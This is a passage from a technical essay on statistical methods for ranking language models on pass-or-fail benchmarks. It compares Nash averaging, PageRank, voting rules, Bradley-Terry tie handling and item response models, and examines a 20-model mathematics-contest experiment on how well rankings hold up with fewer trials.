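If each model's score equals its accuracy, every term is zero, whatever the weights $w_{ij}$. In general, cycles like rock, paper, scissors show up in the residual, the part of the margins that the scores can't explain. On a complete response table the residual is always zero, so HodgeRank reproduces accuracy and finds no cycles. Scorio can also use log-odds instead of margins, but then neither result is guaranteed.

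Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, introduced Nash averaging for cases where cycles do occur. In the Go results they analysed, one version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings.

In Nash averaging, two hypothetical players each choose a model, or a random mix of models, and each player's payoff depends on how well their choice does against the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their mix. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. Each model's score is its expected result against the equilibrium mix.

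With a payoff of $a_i-a_j$, the best choice is the most accurate model, whatever the other player does. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that if payoffs are differences between ratings, the equilibrium puts all its weight on the top-rated model, or equal weight on each top-rated model if several tie. Against this equilibrium, a model's expected share of the points is $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}(a_i-a_{\max})$, so the models rank in order of accuracy.

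The original method uses log-odds as payoffs, but the most accurate model still has better than even odds against every less accurate rival, even if ties are dropped. Nash averaging therefore ranks X first in the eight-question table, while Bradley-Terry ranks Y first.

Balduzzi and colleagues also describe a version in which models face questions instead of each other. One player picks a mix of models, and the other picks the mix of questions that is hardest for them. In the four-model example from the start, the equilibrium puts half the weight on question 4 and half on question 5. A scores 0.5, B scores 0.25, and C and D score zero, although C passed more often than D. If every model fails a question on every trial, all the weight goes to such questions and all the models tie at zero. That makes this version a poor fit for hard pass-or-fail benchmarks.

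The method is attractive because copies of a question don't affect the scores. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three systems average 86, 85 and 84 on three tasks. Adding a near-copy of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the order. Benchmarks such as *DiagnosticIQ* have this problem because software generates many questions from one rule. But giving each rule equal weight would also address it, and would still let the tester choose the weights.

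Google's founders devised PageRank to rank web pages. In Scorio's version, an imaginary walker moves between models. It usually moves to a rival of the current model, favouring those that do well against that model, but 15% of the time it jumps to a model at random. A model's score is the share of time the walker spends there.

PageRank gave the same order as accuracy on all four contests in the experiment by Hariri and colleagues, but it doesn't always do so. Suppose three models have accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0. Their PageRank scores are about 0.450, 0.467 and 0.083, so the second model ranks first. Except when it jumps at random, the walker always moves from the first model to the second, because the third gets no points against the first. Rank Centrality, a related method, lets the walker stay at the same model, and it always gives the same order as accuracy when ties count as half-wins.

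### When ballots are better than averages

The best argument for voting is that it needs no common scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a contest in archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Averaging the raw results would mean adding race times to baskets scored, and converting them to a common scale would require an arbitrary choice. Voting needs only the order of finish in each event. It also needs no formula for the probability of a win. The tester can give an event more weight by counting its ballot more than once. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies voting rules to benchmarks for similar reasons, and can handle missing scores.

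The questions on a single pass-or-fail benchmark already share a scale, since each pass is one correct answer. Treating each question as a voter also doesn't make hard questions count for more, if someone wants that. It gives a question that separates the models widely the same influence as one on which they differ by a single lucky pass.

The argument is stronger when the voters are whole benchmarks. Suppose scores range from 20% to 80% on one benchmark and from 90% to 94% on another. The first will dominate a plain average, whereas ballots give both equal influence. Ballots can also combine accuracy with cost or speed. However, four benchmarks supply only four ballots, and if the 4-point range on the second benchmark is mostly noise, its ballot is too.

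Lanctot and colleagues also object that near-copies of a model, or clones, can distort Elo. In their example, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time. These win rates couldn't come from a complete response table with ties counted as half-wins. In such a table, A's margin over C would equal its margin over B plus B's margin over C, so A's share against C would be 57%.

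### Choosing between voting rules

Anyone who adopts voting must also choose a rule, and no rule that always returns a definite winner has every desirable property. Lanctot and colleagues discuss three:

- **Condorcet consistency:** a model that beats every rival head to head comes first.
- **Population consistency:** if the same model wins on two separate sets of questions, it also wins on the combined set.
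- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of a model doesn't change the ranking of the others.

| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny-Young | Maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population consistency | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Clone consistency | No | No | No | Yes |

A rule can have both of the first two properties only if it can choose at random. Maximal lotteries, which Lanctot and colleagues favour, satisfy both by returning a set of probabilities instead of a single winner. These probabilities are the Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are the margins between votes. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes Nash averaging as a rediscovery of this method that allows other payoffs.

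In the example with F, G and H, Borda's failures change the margin between F and G even though their answers stay the same. F beats G by 7 points to 6 when H is included, but loses by 2 points to 3 when H is left out. Adding a near-copy of H that always finishes just behind it widens F's lead over G from one point to three.

With one trial per question, these conflicts disappear. The most accurate model never loses a head-to-head comparison, a model with the highest accuracy on two sets of questions also has it on the combined set, and adding other models doesn't change any model's accuracy. With repeated trials, the conflicts can return because the ballots omit the size of each gap. Accuracy keeps that information and still has the last two properties, but it can rank first a model that loses to a rival on most questions, as F does to G. A tester who cares about how many questions a model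 does better on, rather than how many answers it gets right, has a reason to prefer a pairwise voting rule. Even then, each model needs enough trials per question for its place on each ballot to reflect more than luck.

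## Whether the methods produce different orders

Constructed examples show that the methods can rank models differently. Hariri and colleagues (ACL 2026) applied 72 ranking methods to the same response tables to see how much the rankings differ on real results.

### The 20-model experiment

The tables come from four mathematics contests with 30 questions each: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024 and 2025, the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT) of February 2025 and the Brown University Math Olympiad (BrUMO) of 2025. Twenty models each answered every question 80 times, producing 192,000 answers and using 7,445 hours of GPU time. The models are openly available and fairly small, with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, appears three times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

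Hariri and colleagues ranked the models by each method on all 80 trials, then compared the other 71 rankings with the ranking by accuracy.

| Contest | Average accuracy | Mean tau-b | Median tau-b | Lowest tau-b | Identical rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62% | 0.941 | 0.989 | 0.682 | 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 53% | 0.934 | 0.947 | 0.771 | 19 |
| HMMT 2025 | 33% | 0.950 | 0.989 | 0.758 | 34 |
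| BrUMO 2025 | 59% | 0.954 | 0.968 | 0.789 | 26 |
| All four pooled | 52% | 0.962 | 0.989 | 0.748 | 22 |

If ties are ignored, a mean between 0.93 and 0.95 implies that a typical method put four to six of the 190 pairs in the opposite order. But the 72 methods include many near-duplicates, such as four versions of minimax and six of HodgeRank, and some of the 72 could not have ranked the models differently from accuracy.

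### Agreement that the algebra guarantees

Nineteen methods matched accuracy exactly on every contest and on the pooled questions. The formulas guarantee this for 16 of them.

Earlier sections covered 11 of the 16: the posterior mean with a flat prior, two versions each of the Rasch model, Davidson's model and Nash averaging, three versions of HodgeRank, and Rank Centrality with ties as half-wins. For Davidson's model, if every pair of competitors meets equally often, the fitted strengths give the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) traces this result to Davidson's 1970 paper.

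The other five are less familiar, but they also reduce to accuracy. α-Rank imagines a population in which one model can replace another, and ranks models by their long-run share of the population. With the settings that Hariri and colleagues used, its formula gives

$$\frac{\Pr(i \text{ replaces } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ replaces } i)} = e^{25(a_i-a_j)},$$

so each model's long-run share is proportional to $e^{25a_i}$, which always rises with accuracy. SerialRank sorts models by a vector computed from how similar their match results are. In one version, this vector is proportional to each model's accuracy minus the average. The other version uses only which model won each pairing, and it recovers the same order because the pairings contain no cycles. A spectral method, which scores models by the main eigenvector of their win rates, also follows accuracy. Thompson sampling draws plausible accuracies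 at random and averages the resulting ranks, so only simulation error can change its order.

The perfect record is an empirical finding for only the remaining three methods: PageRank, the lower bound from Bayes@N, and a version of the Rasch model designed for repeated measurements.

Without the 16 guaranteed matches, the mean tau-b on the four contests falls only slightly, to between 0.915 and 0.941, so the remaining methods agree closely with accuracy on these data.

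Hariri and colleagues also found that the accuracy ranking had the highest average agreement with all the other methods, or came within 0.0005 of the highest. They cite this as support for using it as the reference, but 16 of the other 71 methods are accuracy in another form, which weakens that support.

### Disagreements in the experiment

Bradley-Terry without ties, TrueSkill, and Elo with ties skipped matched the accuracy ranking exactly only on HMMT 2025. Rao-Kupper matched it on HMMT and BrUMO, and Glicko with ties counted as draws matched it on every contest except AIME 2025. None of these methods fell below 0.85 on any contest. Nothing in the algebra explains why the matches cluster on HMMT, the hardest contest, so they may reflect which pairs of models happened to be close there.

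Close pairs are common on AIME 2025, where mean agreement was lowest. Five models averaged between 58.5% and 59.9%, with standard errors of about 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. When two methods order these five differently, the cause may be noise in the answers, even after 80 trials.

The methods furthest from accuracy were mostly ones that discard much of the data or weight the questions very unequally:

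| Method | Lowest tau-b on a single contest | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 0.682 | AIME 2024 |
| Nanson | 0.758 | HMMT 2025 |
| Majority Judgment | 0.779 | AIME 2025 |
| Three-parameter item response model | 0.789 | BrUMO 2025 |
| Inverse-difficulty weighting | 0.811 | HMMT 2025 |

Minimax scores a model by its worst defeat and ignores its results against the other 18 models. With 30 questions, the size of that defeat can take only a few dozen values, so small differences can change the order and ties are likely. Majority Judgment has a similar weakness because it starts from each model's median result across the questions.

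Nanson's low scores may come largely from ties, since it ties models that it removes in the same round. If it removed ten models in the first round, five in the second and three in the third, and then separated the last two, tau-b would be only 0.83 even if it never reversed a pair.

The three-parameter model has to estimate 90 question parameters and 20 abilities from 600 pass counts. Scorio starts every question's guessing floor at 0.25, although an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. It then adjusts each floor to fit the data. If a fitted floor stays too high, a weak model's genuine passes look like guesses and add little to its estimated ability. The results varied widely between contests, and the three-parameter model stayed above 0.85 on two of the four.

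Under inverse-difficulty weighting with the limits that Hariri and colleagues set, a question that at most 1% of attempts pass counts 99 times as much as one that every attempt passes. A handful of successes on these rarely passed questions can therefore decide the order in a hard contest.

One method fits a trend across the 80 trials and ranks models by their estimated ability at the start. Its tau-b was 0.821 on AIME 2024. Independent trials have no trend, so fitting one should mostly add noise, but the trials of gpt-oss-20b at low effort look irregular. The standard deviation of its accuracy between trials was 13 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 14.5 on AIME 2025. Thirty independent answers with fixed chances of passing can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Something other than random sampling probably changed between that model's trials, and this could affect rankings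 from methods that depend on trial order.

Elo may have a related problem, because its fixed step size gives most of the weight to the last six or so of the 80 trials on the pooled questions. When ties were counted as draws, its order on those questions was among the least similar to the other methods' orders.

### Larger pools and unequal question weights

Studies with more models also find high correlations between accuracy and item response methods, but individual models can change rank substantially. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranked 4,272 models with a method that estimates how informative each question is and lets abilities differ between subject areas. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.958 with average scores, and the two shared 19 of their top 20 models. Statistical models can also disagree with each other. A simpler fit that pooled the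 subject areas ranked 271 models more than 1,000 places lower than the full method did.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports correlations between accuracy and estimated ability of 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.96 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but between 23% and 31% of models still moved by more than ten places. The paper says item response theory rewards success on difficult questions and separates models with similar accuracies. Neither claim follows from the basic formulas. The two-parameter model weights a question by its discrimination, not its difficulty. A log-odds scale stretches the gaps between very weak or very strong models, but it also stretches the errors, and stretching alone doesn't change the models' order.

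Differences in discrimination between questions change the order of the models, as the two-parameter formula predicts. Qu and colleagues found that the models' estimated abilities differed more from their accuracy on benchmarks where the questions varied more in discrimination.

Direct weighting by difficulty changed the order modestly in *RankLLM*. Six of its 30 models kept their place, and none moved by more than four places. The bottom ten moved most, by 2.4 places on average, while the model in second place moved by one.

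### Whether a tie is evidence

Much of the disagreement between Bradley-Terry and accuracy comes from how ties are handled. When every model answers every question, Bradley-Terry ranks the models in the same order as accuracy if ties count as half-wins, but it can give a different order if ties are dropped.

The main evidence for dropping draws comes from preference votes. As described earlier, Tang and colleagues predicted votes better when draws left the ratings unchanged. In a further check, ignoring draws also improved the prediction of draws themselves. Draws were 35% more likely on the most objective prompts. Benchmark questions with an answer key are all objective, which seems to strengthen the case for treating a tie as information about the question rather than the models.

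Ameli and colleagues, by contrast, argue that ties are too common to leave out and that a good statistical model should explain them. They give each pair of chatbots its own tie parameter, which is the sum of a contribution from each chatbot. This improved the fit to wins and losses as well as to ties. But their result doesn't show that a tie means two chatbots are equally strong. The more freely the tie parameters can vary between pairs, the less the ties affect the estimated strengths.

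Both studies therefore suggest that a tied vote is weak evidence of equal strength, but this doesn't mean a benchmark ranking should ignore ties. On a voting site, one pair of models may receive more easy prompts than another, and the extra draws would make the two models look closer in strength than they are. All pairs in a complete table face the same questions, and only ties on questions that some models pass and others fail can affect the order.

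In each of the following two invented pairs of models, the better model gives 30 more correct answers than the other over 2,400 question-trials.

| Wins–losses | Ties | Share if ties are skipped | Share if ties are half-wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–35 | 2,300 | 65.0% | 50.6% |
| 515–485 | 1,400 | 51.5% | 50.6% |

A 65–35 split is much stronger evidence than a 515–485 split that the two models differ at all. If the matches were independent and the models equally good, a split at least as uneven as 65–35 would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 515–485 would occur more than a third of the time. But in both pairs, one model's accuracy is 1.25 percentage points higher than the other's.

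Skipping ties therefore makes sense when testing whether a difference is due to luck. But a Bradley-Terry fit without ties gives the first pair a much larger gap in strength, which misleads readers who take strength to mean the chance of a correct answer.

A method that counts ties can still rank models differently from accuracy. The Davidson-Luce model treats each question-trial as one contest in which the models that pass share first place. Firth and colleagues show that, in a balanced tournament, its strengths give the same order as a league table in which tied winners split the points equally. On a benchmark, if $k$ models pass a question-trial, each of them earns $1/k$ of a point. A model that is the only one to pass a question therefore earns as much as a model that passes five questions that four other models also pass. Davidson-Luce thus rewards success on hard questions, which ordinary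 Bradley-Terry does not do directly. The experiment's 72 methods did not include Davidson-Luce.

### Ties in the study of global and pairwise scores

In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared ordinary scores such as accuracy with Bradley-Terry strengths, counting ties as half-wins. Their largest data set, Jigsaw, contains 63,812 online comments that nine programs had labelled as toxic or not. The correct labels for the test comments were unavailable, so the researchers used the majority vote of the nine programs.

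At first, the program whose confidence score was closer to the correct label won each match. This favoured programs that were always fully confident. XGBoost, which gave only scores of 0 or 1, had the lowest accuracy (75%) but the highest Bradley-Terry strength. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.23.

Levtsov and Ustalov then rounded every score to yes or no, which made 88% of matches ties and raised the correlation with accuracy to 0.93. If ties counted as half-wins and every comment were included, the two orders would have to be identical. The remaining difference probably comes from sampling, because the fit used only about 240 random comparisons for each pair, and fewer than 30 of those would be decisive. The program that moved most, from third to fifth, was one of five whose accuracies were within 1.2 percentage points of each other.

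In another test, three programs each gave 1,000 random yes-or-no answers. All three had an accuracy of 0.5, but Bradley-Terry rated one higher, which Levtsov and Ustalov attribute to its larger number of comparisons. They report a correlation of −0.5 between the rankings and conclude that pairwise methods are unsuitable for nearly identical models. Three items are too few to support that conclusion, since without ties the rank correlation can take only four values. The test does show that sampling matches instead of using the full table can favour one of several equally accurate programs.

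They also simulated ties. They took match results for five programs that rewrite text to reverse its emotional tone and replaced a growing share of the results with ties, repeating each setting 1,000 times. The correlation between the Bradley-Terry ranking and the ranking by average score stayed at about 0.8 with up to half of the matches tied. When five items are ranked without ties, a rank correlation of 0.8 can mean that two separate pairs of neighbours have swapped places.

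This is reassuring about lost data, but it doesn't settle the dispute over ties. The simulated ties fell at random, so they carried no information about the programs or the texts. Real ties on a benchmark depend on which questions are easy or hard for the models. Real ties can also be more common. The correlation stayed at about 0.8 with up to half of all matches tied, but on Jigsaw 88% of matches were ties.

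Levtsov and Ustalov recommend ordinary scores when quality is easy to define and pairwise comparisons when it isn't, as with open-ended writing. Answers marked right or wrong are the first kind, so their advice favours ranking models by accuracy.

### Models that would separate the methods

The methods' close agreement on the 20 models may depend on which models they are. Suppose model $i$ is at least as likely as model $j$ to pass each question, and more likely to pass some. Accuracy then ranks $i$ higher, as does any score that gives the questions fixed positive weights. With enough trials, Bradley-Terry without ties must also rank $i$ higher.

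To see why, let $P_{ik}$ be the fitted chance that $i$ beats $k$ in a decisive match. At the maximum of the likelihood,

$$\sum_{k \neq i}\bigl[W_{ik}(1-P_{ik}) - W_{ki}P_{ik}\bigr] = 0,$$

and the same holds for $j$. Against every third model, $i$ wins at least as often as $j$ and loses no more often. If $i$ had the same fitted strength as $j$ or a lower one, each of these terms would be at least as large for $i$ as for $j$. The term for their own matches would be positive for $i$ and negative for $j$. The two sums could not both be zero, so $i$ must have the higher strength.

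With enough data, then, these methods can disagree about two models only if each is better on some questions. A pool of models with wide gaps in ability has few such pairs. On AIME 2025, average accuracies ranged from 19% to 80%, and about 130 of the 190 pairs were more than ten percentage points apart. A method that ordered those pairs correctly and the rest no better than chance would still have a tau-b of about 0.69, so a value above 0.9 is less impressive than it may seem.

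All four contests also test the same subject, and all the models are built for step-by-step reasoning. Much stronger models now exist, and they would probably answer most of these questions correctly, leaving few decisive matches to compare.

Specialised models would be a harder test. The table shows each model's chance of passing in an invented benchmark where half of the questions are mathematics and half are programming.

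| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Accuracy | Bradley-Terry strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 95% | 30% | 62.5% | 3.58 |
| Generalist | 60% | 60% | 60.0% | 3.71 |
| Weak programmer | 0% | 50% | 25.0% | 1 |

Ranking by accuracy puts the specialist first, but Bradley-Terry without ties puts the generalist first, even with unlimited data. The specialist loses many decisive matches to the weak programmer on programming questions, while the generalist loses fewer.

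*JE-IRT* (2025) argues that real models are too specialised for any single order to be meaningful, because models with lower estimated ability often pass questions that higher-ability models fail. One answer per question from each model can't establish that models are specialised, since a stronger model will sometimes fail by chance where a weaker one succeeds. Repeated trials could show whether the weaker model has a higher pass rate on those questions.

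A better experiment would therefore use several models with nearly equal accuracy but different specialities, and give them hundreds of questions in each of several subjects. It would also repeat each question enough times to distinguish a real speciality from lucky answers.

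## Whether a ranking survives fewer trials

Few testers can ask every question 80 times, and many ask each one only once. Hariri and colleagues therefore used their 80 trials to measure how reliable a ranking from a single trial is.

### The single-trial test

For each ranking method, the test has four steps:

1. Keep one of the 80 trials for every question and ignore the other 79.
2. Rank the 20 models from that trial alone.
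3. Use Kendall's tau-b to compare this ranking with one from all 80 trials.
4. Repeat the process for all 80 trials and average the results.

Step 3 can compare the single-trial ranking with either of two rankings from all 80 trials. Agreement with the reference uses the ranking by accuracy, while self-consistency uses the same method's ranking. The two measures are identical when the method ranks by accuracy, but they can differ for a method that orders the models differently over all 80 trials. The standard deviation of the 80 results, or spread, measures how much the result depends on which trial the tester ran.

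Pass@2 and two related scores need at least two trials, which leaves 69 of the 72 methods. Hariri and colleagues report these winners:

| Questions | Closest to the reference | Tau-b | Most self-consistent | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Greedy prior | 0.779 | Rasch, lower bound | 0.804 |
| AIME 2025 | Greedy prior | 0.798 | Rasch, lower bound | 0.834 |
| HMMT 2025 | Accuracy and 20 others | 0.790 | Rasch, lower bound | 0.810 |
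| BrUMO 2025 | Greedy prior | 0.858 | Greedy prior | 0.858 |
| All four pooled | Accuracy and 20 others | 0.865 | Nanson | 0.892 |

The greedy prior adds one greedy answer per question to Bayes@N. On BrUMO, its full ranking is the same as the reference ranking, so its two results are equal.

If we ignore ties, a tau-b of 0.79 means that about 20 of the 190 pairs of models are in the wrong order, and 0.865 means about 13. Ties account for part of the gap between these values and 1. One trial of a 30-question contest can produce only 31 different scores, and if 13 pairs tie, tau-b cannot exceed 0.965 even when every other pair is in the right order.

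Most ranking mistakes should involve models with similar accuracy. On one contest, a model's accuracy typically varies between trials with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the gap between two models varies with a standard deviation of about seven. The weaker model comes out ahead in about 8% of trials if their true accuracies are ten points apart, and in nearly 40% if they are two points apart.

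The 21-way tie for first place mostly follows from the algebra. With one trial, Borda, Copeland and several other rules order the models by accuracy, as shown earlier. The lower bound from Bayes@N does too, although it can give a different order with more trials. After one trial, every $q_m$ is either 1/3 or 2/3, and $q_m(1-q_m)$ is 2/9 either way. Every model therefore has the same $\sigma$, so the lower bound subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves the order unchanged.

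### Stable rankings that miss the target

On the pooled questions, Nanson's rule has the highest self-consistency, at 0.892, but its agreement with the reference is 0.807. A single trial predicts Nanson's full ranking well, but that ranking differs from the order by accuracy. In the extreme case, a method that listed the models alphabetically would have perfect self-consistency and reveal nothing about the models.

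Nanson's many ties probably explain much of this result. Suppose that every single trial orders 160 of the 190 pairs correctly, but the other 30 pairs are so close that a single trial orders them at random. If the full ranking has no ties, the random pairs cancel out on average, and tau-b is

$$\frac{160}{190} \approx 0.84.$$

If the full ranking ties those 30 pairs instead, tau-b becomes

$$\frac{160}{\sqrt{160 \times 190}} \approx 0.92.$$

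The answers are no more predictable than before. Self-consistency is higher only because the full ranking no longer orders the difficult pairs.

The same effect may help the Rasch model with a lower bound, which ranks each model by the fifth percentile of its estimated ability. Scorio computes that percentile on a grid of 21 ability values, so models of similar ability can get the same value and tie. This method is still the best alternative to accuracy on the pooled questions. Its average agreement with the reference is 0.864, nearly the same as accuracy's 0.865, and its spread is 0.035, compared with 0.049 for accuracy. A tester who can run only one trial is therefore less likely to get an unusually bad ranking from it, though some models may share a rank.

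Minimax has the opposite problem to Nanson. Three of its four versions match accuracy with one trial but not with 80. Their self-consistency is only 0.796, so their single-trial rankings are closer to accuracy's full ranking than to their own.

Self-consistency can help someone who has already chosen a method decide how many trials to run. It can't help them choose the method, because a method can be stable for reasons unrelated to how good the models are.

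### Scoring more than right and wrong

Hariri and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored answers on more than correctness. For 11 of the models, they recorded nine features of every answer, including its length, whether the final result was in the requested box, and the probability the model had assigned to its own words. They also recorded the verdict of CompassVerifier-3B, a small model that checks other models' answers.

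Each scoring scheme sorts the answers into categories and gives each category a weight. The conservative scheme gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer with low confidence, −0.10 for a wrong answer with high confidence, and 0 for an invalid one. The verifier-only scheme uses the verifier's most likely verdict instead of the answer key. It gives 1 if that verdict is "correct", 0.1 if it is "wrong", and 0 if it is "irrelevant" or the answer never finished.

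The table gives single-trial results for four of the schemes on the pooled questions.

| Scheme | Agreement with the reference | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.856 | 0.861 |
| Lower scores for long answers | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| Higher scores for boxed correct answers | 0.849 | 0.881 |
| Verifier only | 0.824 | 0.897 |

The schemes that agree less with the reference are more self-consistent. But 11 models form only 55 pairs, so the difference in agreement between the first and last rows is less than one pair. The verifier-only scheme does worse on two of the single contests, with agreement of 0.753 on HMMT and 0.734 on BrUMO, while the conservative scheme stays above 0.80 on both.

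A ranking can be stable because the verifier makes the same mistakes on every trial. If it accepts the same wrong answer from a model each time, the model keeps getting undeserved credit, and more trials can't correct the error.

Low agreement with accuracy is a fault in the verifier-only scheme, which is meant to measure correctness without the answer key. But someone who pays for every token may want a long correct answer to count for less than a short one, and a ranking that reflects this preference should differ from accuracy.

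### What the greedy prior gains and loses

The greedy prior makes single-trial rankings less variable on every contest, but it doesn't always bring them closer to the reference. In this table, alignment is the tau-b between the greedy ranking and the ranking from 80 sampled trials.

| Questions | Alignment | Change in average agreement | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrUMO 2025 | 0.768 | +0.049 | 52% |
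| AIME 2024 | 0.739 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.660 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.635 | −0.022 | 16% |

The prior helps more on contests where greedy and sampled answers rank the models more similarly. But with only four contests, the two columns would be in the same order by chance one time in 24. The gain on AIME 2025 is also small enough to be noise from the resampling.

The prior trades variance for bias. Variance is the random error that changes from trial to trial, and bias is the error that stays the same. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a model's accuracy on one trial, and let $\delta$ be the difference between its greedy score and its true sampled accuracy. We can leave out any difference that all the models share, since it doesn't affect the ranking. The greedy answers have the weight of one trial among $N+1$, so the average squared errors are

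$$\text{accuracy: } \frac{\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{greedy prior: } \frac{N\sigma^2+\delta^2}{(N+1)^2}.$$

With one trial, the prior reduces the error if $\delta$ is less than $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$, or about 1.7 standard deviations. On AIME 2024, $\sigma$ is about five points, and the typical $\delta$ calculated from the published scores is about eight. The error should be about 4.7 points with the prior and 5 without it, a small improvement like the one in the table.

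The formula also helps explain why the prior improves agreement on three of the four contests but lowers it from 0.865 to 0.786 when the contests are pooled. Pooling gives each model 120 questions instead of 30, which roughly halves $\sigma$. The largest $\delta$ at which the prior still helps also falls by about half, from about nine points to between four and five. But pooling doesn't reduce $\delta$ for a model that does badly under greedy decoding on every contest.

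Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 have this problem. Over the 120 questions, Phi-4-reasoning solved 74 under greedy decoding and Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 62. In sampled trials the order reverses, and they average about 71 and 78. Adding the greedy answers to one average trial gives totals of about 145 and 140, so the weaker model, Phi-4-reasoning, still leads. Adding a second average trial puts Phi-4-reasoning-plus narrowly ahead.

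The spread of the agreement scores on the pooled questions falls from 0.049 to 0.031, but average agreement gets much worse. Self-consistency is also lower, at 0.806 compared with 0.865 for accuracy. The greedy answers lose most of their weight as trials accumulate, so they bias the early rankings towards an order that the method no longer produces with more trials.

The comparison also favors the prior, because the prior uses two answers per question while accuracy uses one. A tester could instead use the extra answer for a second sampled trial, which would reduce the squared error to $\sigma^2/2$. This is lower than the error with the greedy prior whenever $\delta$ is larger than $\sigma$. On AIME 2024, the error would be about 3.5 points instead of 4.7. The prior makes more sense if greedy answers already exist from an earlier test.

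Hariri and colleagues advise checking the alignment on a small pilot sample before using the prior. This is hard because even two sampled trials rank the models differently from each other, so a tester needs several to tell whether the greedy ranking differs by more than noise. With that many trials, accuracy contains less noise for the prior to remove.

### What the test favours

As in the earlier comparison with pass@k, using the ranking by accuracy as the reference favors accuracy. With few trials, accuracy differs from the reference only because of the limited data, whereas many other methods also measure something different and would still disagree with it however many trials were run. The test therefore can't establish that accuracy is the right basis for ranking models.

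Despite this advantage, accuracy doesn't always predict its own full ranking best. The greedy prior came closer on AIME 2024 and BrUMO, because a biased estimate can be the better predictor if it has less noise.

Another possible problem is that each single trial is part of the reference, but this has little effect when $N = 1$. The difference between a model's accuracy on one trial and its average over all 80 has a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\frac{1}{80})$. If the reference came from 80 new trials, the variance would be $\sigma^2(1+\frac{1}{80})$. The overlap makes the typical difference only about 1% too small.

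The overlap matters more as $N$ grows. If a tester picks 40 different trials out of the 80, half of the reference is the same answers. The typical difference is then only 58% of what it would be with a new reference, so the ranking looks more stable than it is.

Using 40 trials for the reference and testing on the other 40 would avoid the problem. This would take little work now, because the answers are public. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) announced the release of 1,403,520 model attempts, and the Scorio project page lists a set of 192,000 called Scorio Trace.

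### More trials or more questions

Hariri and colleagues used 7,445 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200 chips to generate their answers, or about 93 for each trial of all 20 models on all four contests. The models produced nearly three billion tokens. Generating 9,600 answers took 48 GPU-hours with gpt-oss-20b at low effort and 894 with LIMO-v2.

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between asking more questions and repeating the same ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources of error. For the accuracy gap between two models, the variance is

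$$\frac{V_q}{M}+\frac{V_t}{MN}.$$

Here $V_q$ measures how much the true gap varies from question to question, and $V_t$ measures the random variation between trials of the same question. More trials reduce only the second term, while more questions reduce both. If the total number of answers $MN$ is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the first is smallest when each question is asked only once.

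In Wang's measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling the answers. If it were exactly half, $V_t$ would be four times $V_q$. The table shows how much uncertainty would remain in the gap, compared with one trial on the original questions.

| Number of answers | All spent on trials | All spent on new questions |
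|---|---|---|
| 4 times as many | 63% | 50% |
| 16 times as many | 50% | 25% |
| 80 times as many | 46% | 11% |

The first few extra trials are nearly as useful as new questions, but later ones quickly become less useful. The uncertainty from the choice of questions stays at 45% however many trials the tester runs.

This limit doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the questions in the benchmark. The single-trial test by Hariri and colleagues fits that case because its reference ranking uses the same questions. The accuracy ranking's agreement with the reference rises from about 0.79 on an average single contest to 0.865 on the pooled set, which takes about as much computation as four trials of one contest. Those four trials would reduce the random variation between trials about as much as pooling does, but they would still cover only 30 questions.

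*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested ways of allocating an evaluation budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. A plan that used two thirds of its budget on repeated answers to the same questions had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that used new questions first and then varied the prompt's wording.

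This is compatible with Wang's finding that variation between trials is often the larger source of error. Wang compares two models on the same questions, which cancels out much of the effect of question difficulty. That effect remains in a single model's accuracy, which the MMLU experiment measured.

New questions help less if they resemble one another. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used school mathematics problems that software had generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's accuracy across samples was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. By the standard formula for such samples, the 100 problems from ten templates gave only about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

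Extra trials are sometimes the best option left because no more questions are available. A contest with 30 problems, for example, can't safely be supplemented with problems from older contests, which may have leaked into the models' training data. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that a comparison of two typical models with one trial per task can reliably detect a gap of about eight percentage points. Averaging over many trials reduces this to between two and four points.

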